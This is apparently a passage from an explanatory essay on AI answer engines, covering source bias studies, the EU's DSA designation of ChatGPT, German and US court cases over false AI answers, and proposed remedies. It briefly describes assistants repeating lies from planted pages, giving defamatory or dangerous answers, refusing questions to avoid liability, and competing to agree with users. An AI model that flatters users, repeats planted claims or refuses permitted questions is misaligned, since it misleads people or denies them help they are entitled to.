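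So one employee could change which sources Grok used for everyone. People noticed the change because Grok repeated its instructions when asked, but a change to the ranking software would have left no text for them to find.

Governments can tilt answers too. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, Aral and colleagues suspect a political reason for the sharp rise in Google's AI answers about Covid, which they write came "almost overnight". They connect it to an order President Trump signed on the first day of his second term, ending government efforts against Covid misinformation online.

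Their data can't show that, because they collected results in autumn 2024 and again from late August 2025. The change could have come at any point in the ten months between. AI answers also became more common in every other subject, but by much less (42% for health). Google had evidently treated Covid as a special case and then stopped, but it may simply have come to trust its product more.

### Do assistants lean left?

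American conservatives often complain that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. Fox News reports that the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that monitors the press, has made this accusation. Fox also asked chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Gemini and Claude left out Fox's new report on his old Reddit posts, ChatGPT mentioned the posts without describing them, and Grok credited the report. Google replied that Gemini is designed to give neutral answers.

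These are single answers to questions that critics chose, and Fox has an interest in whether chatbots cite it. Another of the group's examples, ChatGPT's denial in January that Charlie Kirk had been assassinated, could easily have come from out-of-date training data, like the answer that said Ricky Hatton was alive. Showing that a chatbot favours one side would require many questions and some way of rating the sources.

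Zhou and colleagues used scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The table shows the average for the sites people visited in 2025, weighted by number of visits.

| Where the visits came from | Average slant |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | −0.41 |
| Gemini | −0.42 |
| Ordinary search | −0.43 |
| Grok | −0.47 |
| ChatGPT | −0.48 |
| Claude | −0.72 |

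For four of the five assistants, the average political leaning of the sites visited is within 0.05 of the average for ordinary search. Claude's average is 0.29 further left, about 1.5% of the scale's length. Sites rated near the centre received 53–66% of visits from the assistants, compared with 31% of visits from search. The averages alone wouldn't show this, because a mixture of extremes can also average near zero.

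Part of Claude's difference may come from which assistants publishers block. Publishers that block assistants are mostly centrist or left of centre, and few of them block Claude, so it can still use outlets that ChatGPT can't. Even fewer block Grok, yet Grok is close to the average. Claude's users may also prefer different links.

Aral and colleagues found a tilt in the other direction, with Google's AI Overviews linking to fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search results did. Both studies can be right, because one counted links and the other counted visits, and Zhou's five assistants didn't include AI Overviews. Neither study supports the claim that assistants in general lean further left than search. But two 2025 audits that Zhou and colleagues cite did find a liberal or left-leaning tilt, so the question remains open.

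Whether sources count as left-leaning or right-leaning also depends on where the rater puts the middle. If another organisation rated every outlet one point further right, search would move from −0.43 to +0.57 and each assistant would also move by one point. "Left-leaning" sources would become "right-leaning" even though the links were the same. The gaps between assistants would not change, but they would if raters disagreed about particular large outlets. If one newspaper gets 10% of an assistant's visits, moving its rating by three points moves the assistant's average by 0.3, which is more than the gap between Claude and search.

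Source ratings also can't show whether an answer is slanted, since an assistant can cite a partisan site to refute it. Choosing sources for accuracy can also make them less politically balanced. The publishers that block assistants tend to be both reliable and centrist or left of centre. If that overlap holds among news sites generally, a company that raised its accuracy standards would also shift the political mix of its sources, and critics could reasonably notice the shift without being able to see the reason for it.

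### What European law requires of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online services. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections and to people's physical and mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that OpenAI must undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a record of the adverts it carries. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

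It's unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering page retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too.

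The difference matters because ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every question. If Stan's reading is right, the rules could apply to a question about a supplement one time but not when the same question is asked again.

The duties also concern risks across the whole service. OpenAI could meet them and still give someone a dangerous answer.

### Who pays for a false answer?

Courts have begun to rule on individual false AI answers, mostly in cases brought by the people or companies the answers were about. LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, decided on 28 May that Google was directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protection search engines have when they list other people's pages.

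Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). They reasoned that the text made sense on its own, with no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose much of its value if people generally distrusted it. The experiments on over-reliance support the court's reasoning, since few people open the sources.

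Four days later a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that treating every answer as the company's own could lead to excessive caution. Connor reported in June that Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

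The Munich case may also be less useful against manipulation than it looks. The judges stressed that Google's AI had made connections that none of the linked pages contained. When an assistant only repeats a lie from a planted page, the company can argue that somebody else made the statement.

American companies can make a similar argument under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people write. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that no court has explicitly extended the law to AI-generated text, and in *Can AI Libel You?* the law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that it shouldn't apply.

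The American case that has attracted the most attention is still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 AI answers that he says falsely accused him of crimes and other misconduct. Google doesn't contend that the answers were true. In July, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*), but Delaware requires only that success be conceivable, and Google had accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck also alleges that Google built political bias into its model. His evidence includes the chatbot's own "admission", which is weak because he accuses the same software of inventing facts. The judge left such novel questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

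A person who acts on bad advice has to prove that the answer caused the harm, which is a different problem from the one facing a person the answer defames. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. A ruling in his case would be more relevant to the supplement question than any of the defamation suits.

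### Doctors and financial advisers need permission

Medical and financial regulators already control who may give certain kinds of advice, but it is usually unclear whether their rules cover general assistants. American and EU law both define a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose or treat disease. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, although many people use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, because American regulators can also consider how the company markets it. But a definition based on intention works better for a machine built for one purpose than for an assistant that answers whatever people ask.

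In Britain, a business generally needs authorisation to advise people on whether to buy a particular investment, but not to explain how pensions work. American law exempts publishers of general financial commentary, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied the exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. An assistant that names a fund after a user describes their age, debts and plans looks more like an adviser than a newsletter.

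A strict reading of either set of rules would protect people from bad advice, but it could also push companies to refuse to answer such questions. That would hurt people who can't afford a doctor or an adviser.

### Proposed remedies

Disclosure is the mildest proposal. Aral and colleagues want companies to publish quarterly figures on how often AI answers appear, how often they are wrong and which kinds of site they cite. Klonick and DiResta complain that users have no "ingredient label" for what goes into a model. A label in the answer, such as "the only source for this is the company that sells it", would help in the supplement case. It would help less when a seller hides behind an invented institute. Publishing the ranking rules in full would help manipulators.

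Aral's team also wants outside audits of those figures and access for researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine support access too, and report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The case for giving researchers more data is good, even though they would benefit from it. Anyone can repeat the same Covid queries a year apart and find that Google's policy changed, but only the company's internal records could show why. Another advantage of audits and access is that they give nobody new power over the answers.

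Another of Aral's proposals, a "link-out floor", does give someone that power. It would require answers on public health, elections and emergencies to prominently display a minimum number of varied sources, and would provide a quick appeal when assistants neglect authoritative ones. This could help a voter find the election office. But a government would have to define "authoritative", and the next government could change the definition.

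A duty of care would make AI companies pay when their carelessness causes harm. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold AI companies accountable. Google says that its overviews reflect what is on the web and that people can verify them.

Liability would change what companies spend on checking only if enough victims could sue. In the previous section's example, extra checks cost $200 for each serious error they prevented. Suppose a successful claim costs the company $50,000. If one error in 100 leads to such a claim, each error costs the company $500 on average, which is more than the checks cost. If only one in 1,000 does, each error costs $50 on average, and leaving the errors in is cheaper. The second case seems more realistic because medical harm is hard to trace to a chatbot. Liability also gives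 companies a reason to refuse to answer, since they pay for an emergency their assistant missed but earn nothing for one it caught.

A narrower duty to check an answer only after someone complains avoids some of these problems. The Munich court expected Google to compare a disputed overview with its sources, and Grünecker also accepts that companies should respond properly to complaints. The publishers in that case complained on 2 February 2026. Google sent them to an online form, and on 24 February it asked for more information. A deadline of a few days would be a modest demand, though it can't help when nobody has noticed the error.

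Competition would let people leave an assistant they distrust. In July 2026 the EU set binding rules requiring Google to share search data with rivals, and chatbots that search the web can qualify, according to Search Engine Journal. With more assistants, one company's bad source would also reach fewer people. But users can tell whether an assistant agrees with them more easily than whether it is accurate, since even professional testers' rankings change from one test to the next. Companies may therefore end up competing to agree with users.
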